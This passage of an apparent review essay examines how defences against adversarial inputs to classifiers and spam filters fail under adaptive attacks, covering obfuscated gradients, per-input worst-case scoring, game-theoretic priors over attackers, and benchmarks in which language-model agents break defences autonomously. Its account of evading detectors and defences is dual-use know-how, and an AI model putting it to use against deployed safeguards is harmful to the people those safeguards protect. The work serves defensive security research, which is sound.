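Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss. Seven of the nine ICLR defences made that gradient useless but left plenty of images that fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that can't be differentiated or that computers calculate inaccurately. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence uses randomness. Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use as they pass through a very long computation.

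Thermometer encoding shatters gradients by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers wrote their own attack for encoded images, trained the network against it and measured 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues ran the real classifier forwards but computed the gradient as if each jump were a smooth ramp. This gradient is slightly wrong at every step but accurate enough to guide an attack over many steps. Accuracy dropped to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding made the defence weaker against informed attackers because the weak attack used in training had not prepared the network for stronger ones.

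Designers can often spot the flaw in their own results, because some results are impossible if every attack works as intended. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs.

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | Repeated steps should improve on the first one |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can ignore what he knows and run the black-box attack |
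| Attacks with no limit on distortion sometimes fail | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random sampling finds successful attacks that the gradient misses | A useful gradient should lead to them sooner |
| A larger limit on distortion does not raise the success rate | Everything allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed |

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' tests. Images made to fool a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

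The designers of the error-correcting codes defence misread their results in a similar way. They reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 and cited the decline in accuracy at larger ε as evidence that they were not masking gradients. But an attacker who can move every pixel by half its range can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can beat the 10% accuracy of guessing among ten classes. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code that made the gradient numerically unstable. They removed the chain, changed the loss and, after some further tuning, reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 from 57% to below 5%.

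An evaluation without clear warning signs doesn't prove much either. One of the thirteen defences adds noise to an image and rejects it if the network's class scores shift too much. It catches PGD images because PGD makes the network abnormally confident. It also catches attacks that minimise the change to the image, because the resulting images lie at the boundary between two classes, where noise changes the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning sign in its designers' evaluation, but they then altered attacked images until their class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and once they had allowed for the noise, the detector caught none of the images.

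### Scoring each input by its worst attack

An evaluator who uses good attacks can still overstate robustness if she combines their results incorrectly. Suppose she tries three attacks on three images, and each attack fools the classifier on a different image.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Image B | right | wrong | right | wrong |
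| Image C | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% |

If she reports the most damaging single attack, she reports 67%. A white-box attacker has no reason to commit himself to one program, though. He can run all three on his own copy of the classifier and send whichever altered image works, which leaves the classifier with no correct answers at all. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues both recommend the second calculation. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the classifier is right about image x after attack a, and 0 if it is wrong. The evaluator should report

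mean over x of [ min over a of f(a(x)) ]

and not

min over a of [ mean over x of f(a(x)) ].

Choosing the strongest attack for each image lowers a defence's accuracy at least as much as using the strongest single attack on every image, because the same attack can be chosen every time. Carlini and colleagues say that the two results are often close in practice. Their method also gives each defence a single score, so two defences can be compared even when each does better against a different attack.

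A defender who assigns each of the three attacks a probability of 1/3 for every image also expects 67% accuracy. Her error comes from assuming that the attacker chooses an attack before he sees the image, not from using probabilities. If she simulated his choice separately for each image, as adversarial risk analysis (ARA) requires, she would expect 0%.

### Why the defender's own attackers are a poor test

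The person who designs a defence usually designs the first attacks on it, and she will probably overlook the same things in both. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that the easiest person to fool is yourself. After months of work on a defence, a designer who sees an attack fail is inclined to credit the defence, even though the attack may contain a mistake. Her task is also harder than an attacker's, because a single successful attack refutes her claim that the defence works, and she cannot prove the claim by showing that many attacks failed.

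Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence with the attack used to train it, even if that attack was the strongest known, because training tunes the defence to resist that attack and another is probably stronger now. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the test data that researchers hold back from training. If the designer changes her defence after seeing the attack, she needs a new attack made with knowledge of the new version.

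A defender who simulates attackers from a probability distribution has the same problem. Simulating more senders reduces the sampling error but doesn't change the email owner's assumption about costs, so about 10% of the simulated senders will still remove the payment link and her forecast loss will stay near 424. If the real costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, half the senders will remove the link and she will lose 520. She also chose this filter because it had the lowest forecast loss, and choosing that way tends to favour filters whose losses she has underestimated.

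Outsiders can also fail to break a weak defence. When Carlini and Wagner first ran an adaptive attack on one of the ten detectors, the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. They worked out that their loss function was poorly suited to the search, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector worked.

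### Automated attacks and later practice

Expert attacks take a lot of labour, so researchers have tried to standardise them. AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) runs the same four attacks on every defence. It is convenient and hard to misuse, but it doesn't adapt to the defence under test. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built a tool that searches for a suitable attack. It first looks for parts of the network that it can remove or smooth over to get a usable gradient. It then assembles a sequence of attacks from a library of algorithms, settings and loss functions. It chooses each new attack for its success on the images that the earlier ones failed on, so the search applies the per-input rule. On ten of the 24 defended models they tested, the tool produced 3.0% to 50.8% more successful attacks than AutoAttack. On the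 others, it did about as well or slightly better.

A good score under AutoAttack alone can therefore greatly overstate a defence's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had insisted that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Yao and colleagues claim to have automated only the trial and error with known components, and leave people to invent new attacks.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks had broken twelve recent defences for language models, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

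### The limits of a break

A successful attack refutes a claim about one defence under one threat model. Tramèr and colleagues say that the techniques they broke may have some merit, and that particular versions of them may improve robustness. A broken defence may still stop attackers who don't know about it. The eleventh-class detector caught 98.5% of attacks by uninformed attackers and none by informed ones, so if half of all attackers were informed, it would still catch about 49% of attacks. Whether that is worth having depends on how many attackers are informed, which is disputed, and on what the owner gives up to use the defence. Experiments with an informed attacker don't measure either of these.

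Carlini and colleagues accept a version of this point when they discuss defences that reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, as many do. They write that any such reduction may be unacceptable if an attack is very unlikely and the resulting errors would do little harm. To apply that advice, a defender has to estimate how likely attacks are and how much harm they would do, so she still needs a probability model of attackers, at least for deciding whether to install the defence.

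These four studies cover 34 defences, none of them derived from an explicit probability distribution over attackers' goals. The failures are good evidence that designers overrate their own tests, but they don't show how a defence built by ARA would fare against the same kind of attack.

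## The case for uncertainty about goals but not about knowledge

A defender can accept that every attacker will know her defence and still be unsure what he wants. Many researchers who model security as a game assume that the attacker sees the defence and responds as well as he can, and they assign probabilities only to his goals, costs and resources. After seeing the defence, an attacker can choose his attack more easily than he can choose what a stolen account is worth to him or how long he needs to rewrite an email. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) draw a similar line between accidents and attacks in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, where they write that an intentional attack "turns every parameter of nature into an attacker's choice".

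Rios Insua and colleagues allow for more uncertainty than this, because their defender is also unsure what the attacker believes. But they accept that when the defender moves first, it can be useful to assume the attacker has perfect knowledge, because the attacker then has time to learn about the system by watching it.

With the attacker's knowledge fixed, the defender chooses d to minimise

sum over types τ of π(τ) · C(d, b(d, τ))

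where, as before, π(τ) is the probability of type τ and b(d, τ) is his best response. This is the Bayesian Stackelberg problem, which adversarial risk analysis (ARA) also arrives at when the attacker moves second. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before choosing his own. The game is Bayesian if the leader has a prior over follower types.

### From known costs to a prior over costs

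*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applies the leader-follower model to spam filters without a prior. The filter's owner commits to a model and discloses it. The senders then alter their emails to minimise their own loss, which is the sum of the loss from being blocked and a penalty that grows with the square of the alteration. If several alterations suit the senders equally well, the owner prepares for the one that is worst for her. Brückner and Scheffer consider worst-case defences often too pessimistic, because a fraudster's goal of making money is not the exact opposite of an email provider's goal.

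The model takes the senders' costs as known, and its forecast is sensitive to them. When Brückner and Scheffer raised the weight on the penalty from 4 to 1,024, the model's senders added or deleted about 2 words per spam message instead of about 32. They set the weight by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best on held-out parts of the training data.

Each filter was trained on 400 of the oldest messages in each of four email collections and tested on later mail. The filter that modelled senders as self-interested did significantly better than the worst-case filter in 48 comparisons and significantly worse in 9. This is decent evidence that modelling senders as self-interested better predicts how email changes over time. But the people who sent that mail had never seen either filter, so the test can't show which filter would lose less to a sender who had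 studied it.

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, had already used a prior over follower types in a model of patrols. A security robot visits a few houses in some order, and a robber watches long enough to learn how often it takes each route, but not which route it will take today. Robbers differ in how much they value the goods in each house and how much they would lose if caught. Suppose a house holds goods worth 10 to a robber and the patrol would catch him there half the time. If capture means a loss of 5, he expects to gain 2.5 from robbing the house. If it means a loss of 15, he expects to lose 2.5 and looks for a better target. The two robbers know the same things about the patrol but respond differently. A scheduling system built on their algorithm was then in trials at Los Angeles International Airport.

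They also use a small game to show that a defender can gain by letting the other side see her move. In each cell, the defender's payoff comes first.

| | Attacker plays c | Attacker plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both move at once, a is better for her whatever he does, so he expects a and plays c, and she gets 2. If she commits to b and he sees it, he plays d, and she gets 3. Committing helps her because both of them prefer the second outcome to the first. When everything he gains is her loss, no outcome is better for both than another, and showing him her move can't help her.

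Bayesian Stackelberg problems are NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can solve every large one quickly. In a game where a patrol visits two of four houses, the algorithm of Paruchuri and colleagues handled 14 types of robber in about 400 seconds, while two older methods handled five types in half an hour. That patrol has only 12 possible routes, whereas a malware classifier with 76 yes-or-no features must classify 2⁷⁶ possible programs.

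Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, brought a prior over the adversary's goals into machine learning, but in their game the two sides move at the same time. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, extended the method to other cost functions. In the equilibrium they look for, each type of attacker makes his best response to the learner's actual model, as he would if he knew it. The learner takes those responses as given and ignores that a different model would provoke different attacks, so she gives up the leader's advantage of steering the attackers.

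Guo and colleagues tested their method on 4,601 emails. When the prior over the attacker's costs was broad, a learner that used the whole prior made smaller errors than one that replaced it with its average. When the prior was narrow, the simpler learner also did fairly well. These results favour representing the spread of attackers' costs, but the test conditions were favourable. Guo and colleagues drew the attackers' costs from the same prior that the learner held, so the learner's prior was correct. The attackers also played equilibrium strategies computed on the test emails and did not respond to the model each learner had trained.

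Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, study classification and show how to keep the number of choices the defender must make manageable. In their model, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, but attacker types differ in how much they value each possible attack. The defender chooses how often to flag each input. Suppose a certain type gains 5 if an attack gets through and loses 1 if she catches it. She can hold his expected gain from that attack to 2 by flagging it half the time, since 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. She can set a ceiling like this for each type, then flag every input at the lowest rate that respects all the ceilings. The number of quantities she has to choose grows with the number of types, not with the number of possible inputs. She uses her prior over types to set the ceilings. It may be worth accepting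 many false alarms to keep the ceiling low for a common type of attacker, but not for a rare one. Roussillon and Loiseau derive this for simultaneous moves and note that the defender's strategy has the same min-max property if the attacker moves second.

### A bound on what any prior can achieve

Suppose a defender has to choose between three defences, and attackers have two attacks. The table gives her loss in each case.

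| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

From past incidents, she expects nine attackers in ten to use attack 1, whichever defence she chooses. Her expected loss is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 with A, 0.82 with B and 0.4 with M, so she chooses A. An attacker who sees A and wants to do the most damage will use attack 2, and she loses 0.9. With M, the worst-case defence, she would have lost 0.4.

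The same thing happens with any table. Call an attacker fully opposed if the attack that serves him best is always the one that costs the defender most, so that C(d, b(d)) is the maximum over a of C(d, a). The worst-case defence, d_W, is the one that makes this maximum as small as possible. If the defender uses a prior to choose some defence d₁ from the same set, then

C(d₁, b(d₁)) = max over a of C(d₁, a) ≥ min over d of [ max over a of C(d, a) ] = C(d_W, b(d_W)).

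The inequality holds because the smallest value over all defences can't be larger than the value for any one of them. This argument doesn't use the prior, so it holds however much data went into the prior. Against a fully opposed attacker who makes his best response, no defence chosen with a prior can lose less than the worst-case defence.

It can lose the same amount. If the defender had thought the two attacks equally likely, she would have expected to lose 0.5 with A or B and 0.4 with M, and she would have chosen M. Any prior that gives attack 1 a probability between 37.5% and 62.5% leads her to the same choice. (Choosing between A and B by tossing a coin doesn't help here, since she would lose 0.5 on average to either attack.)

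The bound only compares defending with a prior to the worst-case defence. A defender with a prior may still do much better than one who trains a classifier in the ordinary way and ignores attackers.

### Three ways around the bound

Attackers may not be fully opposed to the defender, but for this to be so, their interests have to differ from hers over the attacks themselves. An attacker may want something that only one attack gets him, or he may bear costs that the defender doesn't share. The fraudster who would lose most of his income by removing a payment link is an example. Brückner and Scheffer's fraudster has no interest in the email provider's false alarms, but a point made by Roussillon and Loiseau shows that this difference alone isn't enough. He can't change how many harmless emails the filter blocks, so that part of the provider's loss is constant for him, and he may still do best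 by choosing the attack that hurts her most.

Suppose that every attacker knows which of the three defences is in place, but only a share q of them want to do as much damage as possible. The others want only what attack 1 gets them. With A, the defender loses

(1 − q) × 0.1 + q × 0.9 = 0.1 + 0.8q

on average, and with M she loses 0.4. A is therefore the better choice as long as fewer than 37.5% of attackers are fully opposed. The sum is the same if the others would like to use attack 2 but don't have the skill or the money, which is how a distribution over resources can help her. A worst-case defender plans for the most capable attacker even if he is rare.

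Some attackers may also fail to make their best response, because they don't know the defence or don't think it through. Suppose now that a share q are fully opposed and respond to what they see, and that the rest attack as the defender forecast, with nine in ten using attack 1. With A, she loses

(1 − q) × 0.18 + q × 0.9 = 0.18 + 0.72q,

which is below 0.4 as long as q is under about 31%.

The two break-even shares are close but rest on different facts. The 31% figure depends on most attackers remaining ignorant or careless, which can change if someone publishes the defence or a working attack on it. A defender who assumes that all attackers know the defence gives up this second way around the bound, but her estimate doesn't fail when the design leaks. The 37.5% figure depends on what attackers want, which a leak doesn't directly change. But if it becomes known that A is weak against attack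 2, more people who want what attack 2 offers may turn up, and people who wanted only attack 1 may go elsewhere because A stops them. The probabilities of the types then depend on d as well, so a prior estimated under an earlier defence will be wrong for A. None of the four models above allows for this.

A third way around the bound arises when the defender can't find the worst-case defence. The proof compares d₁ with the true minimum, which nobody can compute for neural networks. A defender who looks for the worst-case defence but knows only about attack 1 will choose A, believe that she can't lose more than 0.1, and lose 0.9. A defender who gives each attack a probability of 50% will choose M. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks failed in roughly the first way against a many-step attack. Training against a broad distribution of attacks might therefore approximate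 the worst-case defence better than training against a single attack wrongly believed to be the strongest.

In that case the distribution is valuable because it makes the defender consider more attacks. Its accuracy about real attackers matters little, since the prior of 50% leads her to M even if every attacker would use attack 2. The advantage disappears once the rival searches as widely. So if a prior-based defence beats adversarial training in an experiment against fully opposed attackers, the adversarial training had not reached the worst-case defence, and training against stronger attacks may do as well as the prior-based defence.

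Brückner and Scheffer's spam results are hard to interpret partly for this reason. The worst-case version of their game doesn't meet the conditions for their efficient solution method, so they had to solve it another way. Where it performed worse than the other version, the cause may be the pessimism they object to, the different optimisation, or both.

### Sets of priors

A defender who accepts that some attackers are not fully opposed to her still has to estimate the share who are. Suppose she believes that 20% are fully opposed, so she chooses A and expects to lose 0.26. If the true share is 60%, she loses 0.58, when she would have lost 0.4 with M. Often she won't have good grounds for any exact figure.

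Robust Bayesian analysis is a branch of statistics for people in this position. Instead of one prior, the defender writes down a set Γ of priors that she considers reasonable, and she judges each defence by the member of the set that makes it look worst. She chooses d to minimise

max over π in Γ of [ sum over τ of π(τ) · C(d, b(d, τ)) ].

If she is confident that between 10% and 30% of attackers are fully opposed, the worst case for A is 30%, which gives a loss of 0.34, so she still chooses A. If she can only narrow the share to between 10% and 50%, the worst case for A is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.5, so she chooses M.

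If the set contains a single prior, this rule reduces to the Bayesian Stackelberg problem. If the set contains every possible distribution over types, the worst one puts all its probability on the most damaging type, because an average loss can't exceed the largest loss. If those types include a fully opposed attacker who can use any attack, the rule gives the worst-case defence. The robust games that Aghassi and Bertsimas proposed in 2006 are close to this worst-case end. As Guo and colleagues describe them, the payoffs come from a bounded set and the distribution over that set is completely unknown.

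The set can also be built around a forecast. The defender might trust her original figures, with nine in ten using attack 1, for a share 1 − ε of attackers and allow the remaining ε to do anything at all. Statisticians call this ε-contamination. The worst member of the set has the remaining attackers all use whichever attack hurts most, so a defence's score is

(1 − ε) × expected loss under the forecast + ε × largest possible loss.

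For A this is 0.18 + 0.72ε, the same expression as before, and she keeps A as long as ε is below the break-even share of about 31%. She can therefore also use the break-even share when she doesn't know how many attackers adapt, since she only has to decide whether she is willing to say that fewer than about 31% do.

A defender who chooses M because the share might be as high as 50% loses 0.4 whatever the true share is. If it is 10%, she would have lost only 0.18 with A, so her caution has added 0.22 to her loss. If it is 50%, M reduces her loss by just 0.1. A defender who wanted to minimise her maximum regret would choose A given the same set of priors, since her regret could reach 0.22 with M but only 0.1 with A. It is far from obvious that the worst prior in the set should decide the matter alone, particularly if she included the upper end only because she couldn't rule it out.

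She can do better if she chooses repeatedly and learns from the results. *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* considers a learner with a prior over everything the adversary will do, who finds out after each round how well every option would have done. Her regret, which is how much worse she does than the best single option in hindsight, splits into the regret she expected under her prior and an excess that measures how robust the prior is. With a finite number of options, the method achieves the best possible rates for this kind of problem. The owner of an email filter usually gets much less feedback. She sees what her filter blocked and some of what her users reported, but not how senders would have responded to a filter she never installed.

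## Whether real attackers know the defence

Some attackers would do more damage if they knew which defence they faced. A defender who relies on their ignorance has to estimate how many such attackers there are and how long they will stay ignorant. In the example with three defences, she could keep the defence that suited her forecast only while fewer than about 31% of attackers both knew it and wanted to do as much damage as possible. There is little evidence about real attackers, and most of it concerns their methods rather than what they know.

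### Objections to assuming full knowledge

Rios Insua and colleagues think that hardly anyone except an insider has perfect knowledge. They consider partial knowledge the most common situation in security, particularly when the two sides act in turn and each has information it won't share.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, object to Carlini and Wagner's demand that anyone who proposes a detector show that an attacker aware of it can't evade it. They complain that Carlini and Wagner made this demand "without elaboration" and left out false alarms. A detector that flags every input misses no attacks, so the demand must be for one that catches nearly every attack and rarely flags an ordinary input. Miller and colleagues think this may be impossible when the attacker knows everything, including the score at which the detector raises an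 alarm, and the defender knows nothing about the attacker.

Miller and colleagues accept that an attacker may well know the classifier. He can guess its type, train a substitute on similar data, or learn its behaviour by querying it. The detector is harder to study because designers have proposed many kinds, none of them standard, and he may be unable to query it if the system doesn't tell him when it has caught something. They conclude that he would need an insider's help to learn about it, and that organisations should deal with insiders separately, for example by restricting and monitoring their access. They would test a detector against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but nothing about the detector.

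Part of this argument was out of date when they made it. They state that nobody had shown that a detector built by the attacker would behave much like the deployed one. But two years earlier, Carlini and Wagner's attacks on one copy of the eleventh-class detector had nearly always fooled a separately trained copy. The attacker did need to know the type of detector, and the eleventh-class detector was part of the classifier. A detector separate from the classifier might be harder to copy.

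Miller and colleagues also report how much attackers gained from knowing about ADA, their group's anomaly detector. Larger alterations are more likely to fool the classifier but easier to detect, so moderate ones work best for attackers. At the most successful attack strength on CIFAR-10, about 13% of attacks by attackers who didn't know about the detector both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. When the attacker also knew the detector, about 25% did. ADA's designers wrote the informed attack themselves, so an outsider might do better than 25%.

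### What recorded attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares research on attacks with what happens in practice. Four of its six authors worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude from what they call abundant real-world evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics. Their material includes 100 phishing pages they describe as evasive and data from a 2021 anti-phishing contest. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to make a real attack.

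Lists of real incidents can also mislead. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews allegedly real attacks, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE. One of the paper's categories covers attacks that academics staged without malice, sometimes against live products. Another covers attacks that would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

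This is decent evidence that few criminals were using the attacks common in the research literature, at least up to 2022. A later paper on intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), repeats the claim but cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for it, so it adds little evidence about the years since.

The evidence is much weaker on whether attackers know the defence. Computing a gradient is only one way to search for an input that gets through. A phisher who edits his page until the filter accepts it has adapted to the filter without computing a gradient, and with enough edits he may come close to his best response. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats the difference as one of efficiency. An attacker without gradients would follow much the same strategy, but would try random changes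 and keep the best one instead of using a gradient to find the changes that matter.

Attackers also have no reason to use a difficult method while an easy one works. Records of simple tactics therefore show how attackers behaved against the defences of the time, many of which those tactics could beat. Successful evasions are less likely to be recorded, because the victim may never notice them.

Intrusion detection systems, which watch a network's traffic for signs of a break-in, are a better case for the sceptics. *A No-Defense Defense* points out that outsiders can't see the model's gradients, that the system isn't designed to answer their queries, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. On this view, the practical attacks are changes that require no knowledge of the model. This argument depends on what an outsider can observe,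 which is easier to check for a given system than the habits of criminals in general.

### How attackers find out

Athalye and Carlini answer that even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in use, since under the usual definition he lacks only the defence's exact parameters. They add that, in their experience, schemes that fail white-box tests also tend to fail black-box ones. This observation isn't based on a count, but a plausible explanation is that secrecy makes any inputs that fool the defended classifier harder to find without removing them.

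An attacker can build a substitute for a classifier by querying it, then design attacks on the substitute. Miller and colleagues did this with a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Attacks designed on the substitute also fooled the original more than 80% of the time when any wrong answer would do, and 56% of the time when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. A substitute is therefore less useful to a fraudster who needs one specific verdict than the higher figure suggests. This distinction disappears when there are only two classes, as in a spam filter, because only one wrong answer is possible.

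Querying takes time and may reveal the attacker. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues had an attacker send 280 queries in one round and double the number each round after that, up to 4,480. They ran their anomaly detector on batches of these queries. In the later rounds, with large enough batches, it scored above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the attacker's substitute model was still not very accurate. But the attacker was using an existing method that did not account for such a detector.

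*On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, by Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, describes a case in which attackers took a defence into account. The defence, Blacklight, rejects queries that look too much like earlier ones. Other researchers got past it by adapting existing attacks to use the rejections as information. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest hiding the rejections, but they expect that an attacker could still find a way to detect them. They also note that operators usually freeze a model once they have validated it, which gives attackers a fixed target to explore.

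Defenders sometimes publish the details of their defences. Both teams whose defences Athalye and Carlini broke in 2018 had released their source code. An attacker who finds a way through a defence can also sell or post the method, so people who could never have found it themselves can use it. Knowledge of the method can then spread from one attacker to nearly all of them within days.

### What past attacks can teach the defender

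A defender who fits her prior to past attacks still has to guess, because those attacks were responses to her previous defence. In the email example, no sender deletes the suspicious phrase while there is no filter, whether deleting it would cost him 0.1 or 1.9. The owner therefore can't learn that cost from old emails, however many she collects. If she assumed that senders would keep behaving the same way, she would block the phrase and could lose far more than she expected.

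Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Identifying Adversary Characteristics from an Observed Attack*, try to get more out of the data. Their method, SHERLOC, treats an attack as the solution to the attacker's own problem and works backwards. It describes him by what he believes about the defender's model (k), what changes he is able to make (m) and what he is trying to achieve (g). The defender has a prior over all three and looks for the combination that maximises

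λ · log p(k, m, g) + log p(observed attack | best attack for k, m, g).

The second term allows for attackers who don't quite find the best attack. The weight λ sets how much the defender trusts her prior, and she should raise it if she thinks the attacker is careless.

Choi and colleagues measure error as the distance between the attacks that the inferred attacker and the real attacker would make. They compare this error with that of a defender who uses the most probable attacker under her prior. Each row of the table covers 100 trials with different attackers.

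| Defender's model | Median reduction in error | Largest reduction | Trials with any reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 99% | 99.7% | 91% |
| Logistic regression | 13% | 85% | 66% |
| Small neural network | 25% | 72% | 84% |

The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because attacks are easy to predict in the linear case. The attacker wants to push the prediction as far as possible from its original value. If the model multiplies an input x by a matrix M, adding a change α shifts the prediction by M(x + α) − Mx = Mα. The input cancels out, so his best change is the same for every input. One observed attack therefore shows the defender nearly everything she has to predict. The typical gain is modest in the other two models, which lack this shortcut.

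A defender may also predict the attack without being able to identify the attacker's beliefs, abilities and goals. Choi and colleagues prove that in the linear case, for any choice of two of these, some version of the third would make the observed attack his best one. Only the prior makes one explanation more probable than another. In these experiments, the prior for his beliefs is centred on the defender's actual model, which amounts to assuming that the attacker is fairly well informed.

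This ambiguity does little harm while the defence stays the same, since every explanation that fits predicts the same attack. But if the defender changes the defence, two attackers who behaved identically before may now respond differently. Her inferences about an attacker's goals and abilities may carry over to the new defence, but her inferences about his beliefs concern the old model. Choi and colleagues report no test in which attackers respond to a new defence, and they leave to future work the question of how a defender could use the inferences to defend better. Their further experiments use up to 5,000 observed attacks and check predictions on new inputs, but in some of them the defender already knows part of the answer, such as the attacker's real goals and abilities when she is inferring his beliefs.

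The email owner could learn more by varying her defence. If she blocked the phrase for a random tenth of her users and watched what arrived in their mailboxes, she would start to see which senders remove it from their emails and how soon. Senders who don't distinguish between recipients would respond less to this partial block, so she would still underestimate how many would adapt to a full one.

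### The falling cost of adapting

Any forecast that assumes adapting an attack takes a lot of work will be wrong if adapting becomes easy. The 2021 tool by Yao and colleagues already reduced the expert labour involved. It needs the defended model's implementation but not its training data or training method, so someone who obtained only the running system could use it.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could, on their own, break defences against altered inputs. They used two sets of defences, one resembling homework exercises and one taken from real research code. The success rates were 75% on the exercises and 13% on the real defences in the version first posted in March 2025, and 87% and 37% in the published abstract. The later figures are for the strongest ensemble of agents, so the increase doesn't measure progress in any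 single model.

The public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover GPT-4o, o1, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the 37% figure probably understates what current systems could do. But breaking research code is easier in one respect than attacking a company's filter, because the attacker has the code.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that automation will spread to attackers who do not yet have it. They expect attackers to train systems using only the target's verdicts, through reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and reward. Such a system follows a gradient of its own success rate without access to the target's internals, so they predict that attackers "will compute gradients after all". They support this by argument and do not measure how often it works.

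Easier adaptation affects some forecasts more than others. Suppose a language model can rewrite a scam so well that losing the suspicious phrase costs each sender half as much as before. Costs then range from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, so every sender gains by deleting the phrase, and the owner who blocks it loses 670 instead of 490. But better writing doesn't replace the income a fraudster loses by removing the payment link. A prior over what attackers want is therefore likely to stay accurate for longer than a prior over how much effort they will make.

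### How long ignorance lasts

A rough calculation suggests that the defender's time depends mostly on whether attackers share what they find. Suppose there are 100 attackers, and each one who doesn't yet know the defence has the same chance of working it out in any given month. The defender has until about 31% of them know it if they never share, but only until the first one works it out if that attacker tells everyone.

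| Monthly chance for each attacker | Time until 31% know, without sharing | Average time until the first one knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 30 years | about 10 months |
| 1% | about 3 years | about 7 weeks |
| 5% | about 7 months | about 1 month |

The chances are invented, but comparing the columns shows that sharing shortens the defender's time far more than a tenfold increase in each attacker's skill does when nobody shares.

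A defender can therefore reasonably put much of her prior weight on uninformed attackers where outsiders get little feedback, where few people attack and they don't cooperate, and where no single success would do great harm. An internal fraud check that silently passes suspicious cases to a human reviewer might meet these conditions for a year or more. So might an intrusion detector that a company built for itself, if its design stays private. A public email filter doesn't meet them for long, because a spammer can open an account with the same provider and see what arrives. If the defender has published the code or the weights, she should assume from the start that serious attackers know the defence.

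Once attackers know the defence, the defender can try changing it so that they no longer do, but new parameters alone may not help much. As the eleventh-class detector showed, old attacks could still work after a known design is retrained on fresh data. The defender would need a defence that fails on different inputs, and would have to confirm this by testing it against the old attacks and then against new ones designed for it.

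## Whether the reported gains survive an attack on the defended classifier

Most of the measured gains from modelling attackers probabilistically come from two sets of experiments, one by Gallego and colleagues and one by Arce and colleagues. In some of these experiments, the attacker targeted the defended classifier. In others, the attacker targeted the base classifier, and the resulting attacks were then used to test the defence. Testing with attacks on the base classifier makes any defence look stronger than it is, and the results are especially suspect when the defence is built on a forecast.

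### A forecast that fails because the defender acts on it

AB-ACRA, the algorithm that works out what an input might have looked like before an attack, simulates attackers who want to fool something close to the base classifier, but real attackers have to fool AB-ACRA itself. It uses the simulation to classify inputs, so an input is suspicious if it looks like a forecast attack but not if it looks like an improbable one. An attacker who knows the forecast can therefore improve their chances of fooling AB-ACRA by choosing an attack the defender considers improbable.

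For example, suppose an email provider has an old filter that recognises all spam by its contents, but lets through any email containing X or Y, two words typical of honest mail. Every spammer therefore adds one of the two. The provider receives 1,000 spam emails and 1,000 honest ones. Of the honest emails, 200 contain X, another 200 contain Y, and none contains both, so an email with both words must be spam. To choose a new rule to add, the provider forecasts the spam by simulating senders who face the old filter. X fits more naturally into their text than Y, so the provider forecasts that 95% of them will add X and 5% will add Y.

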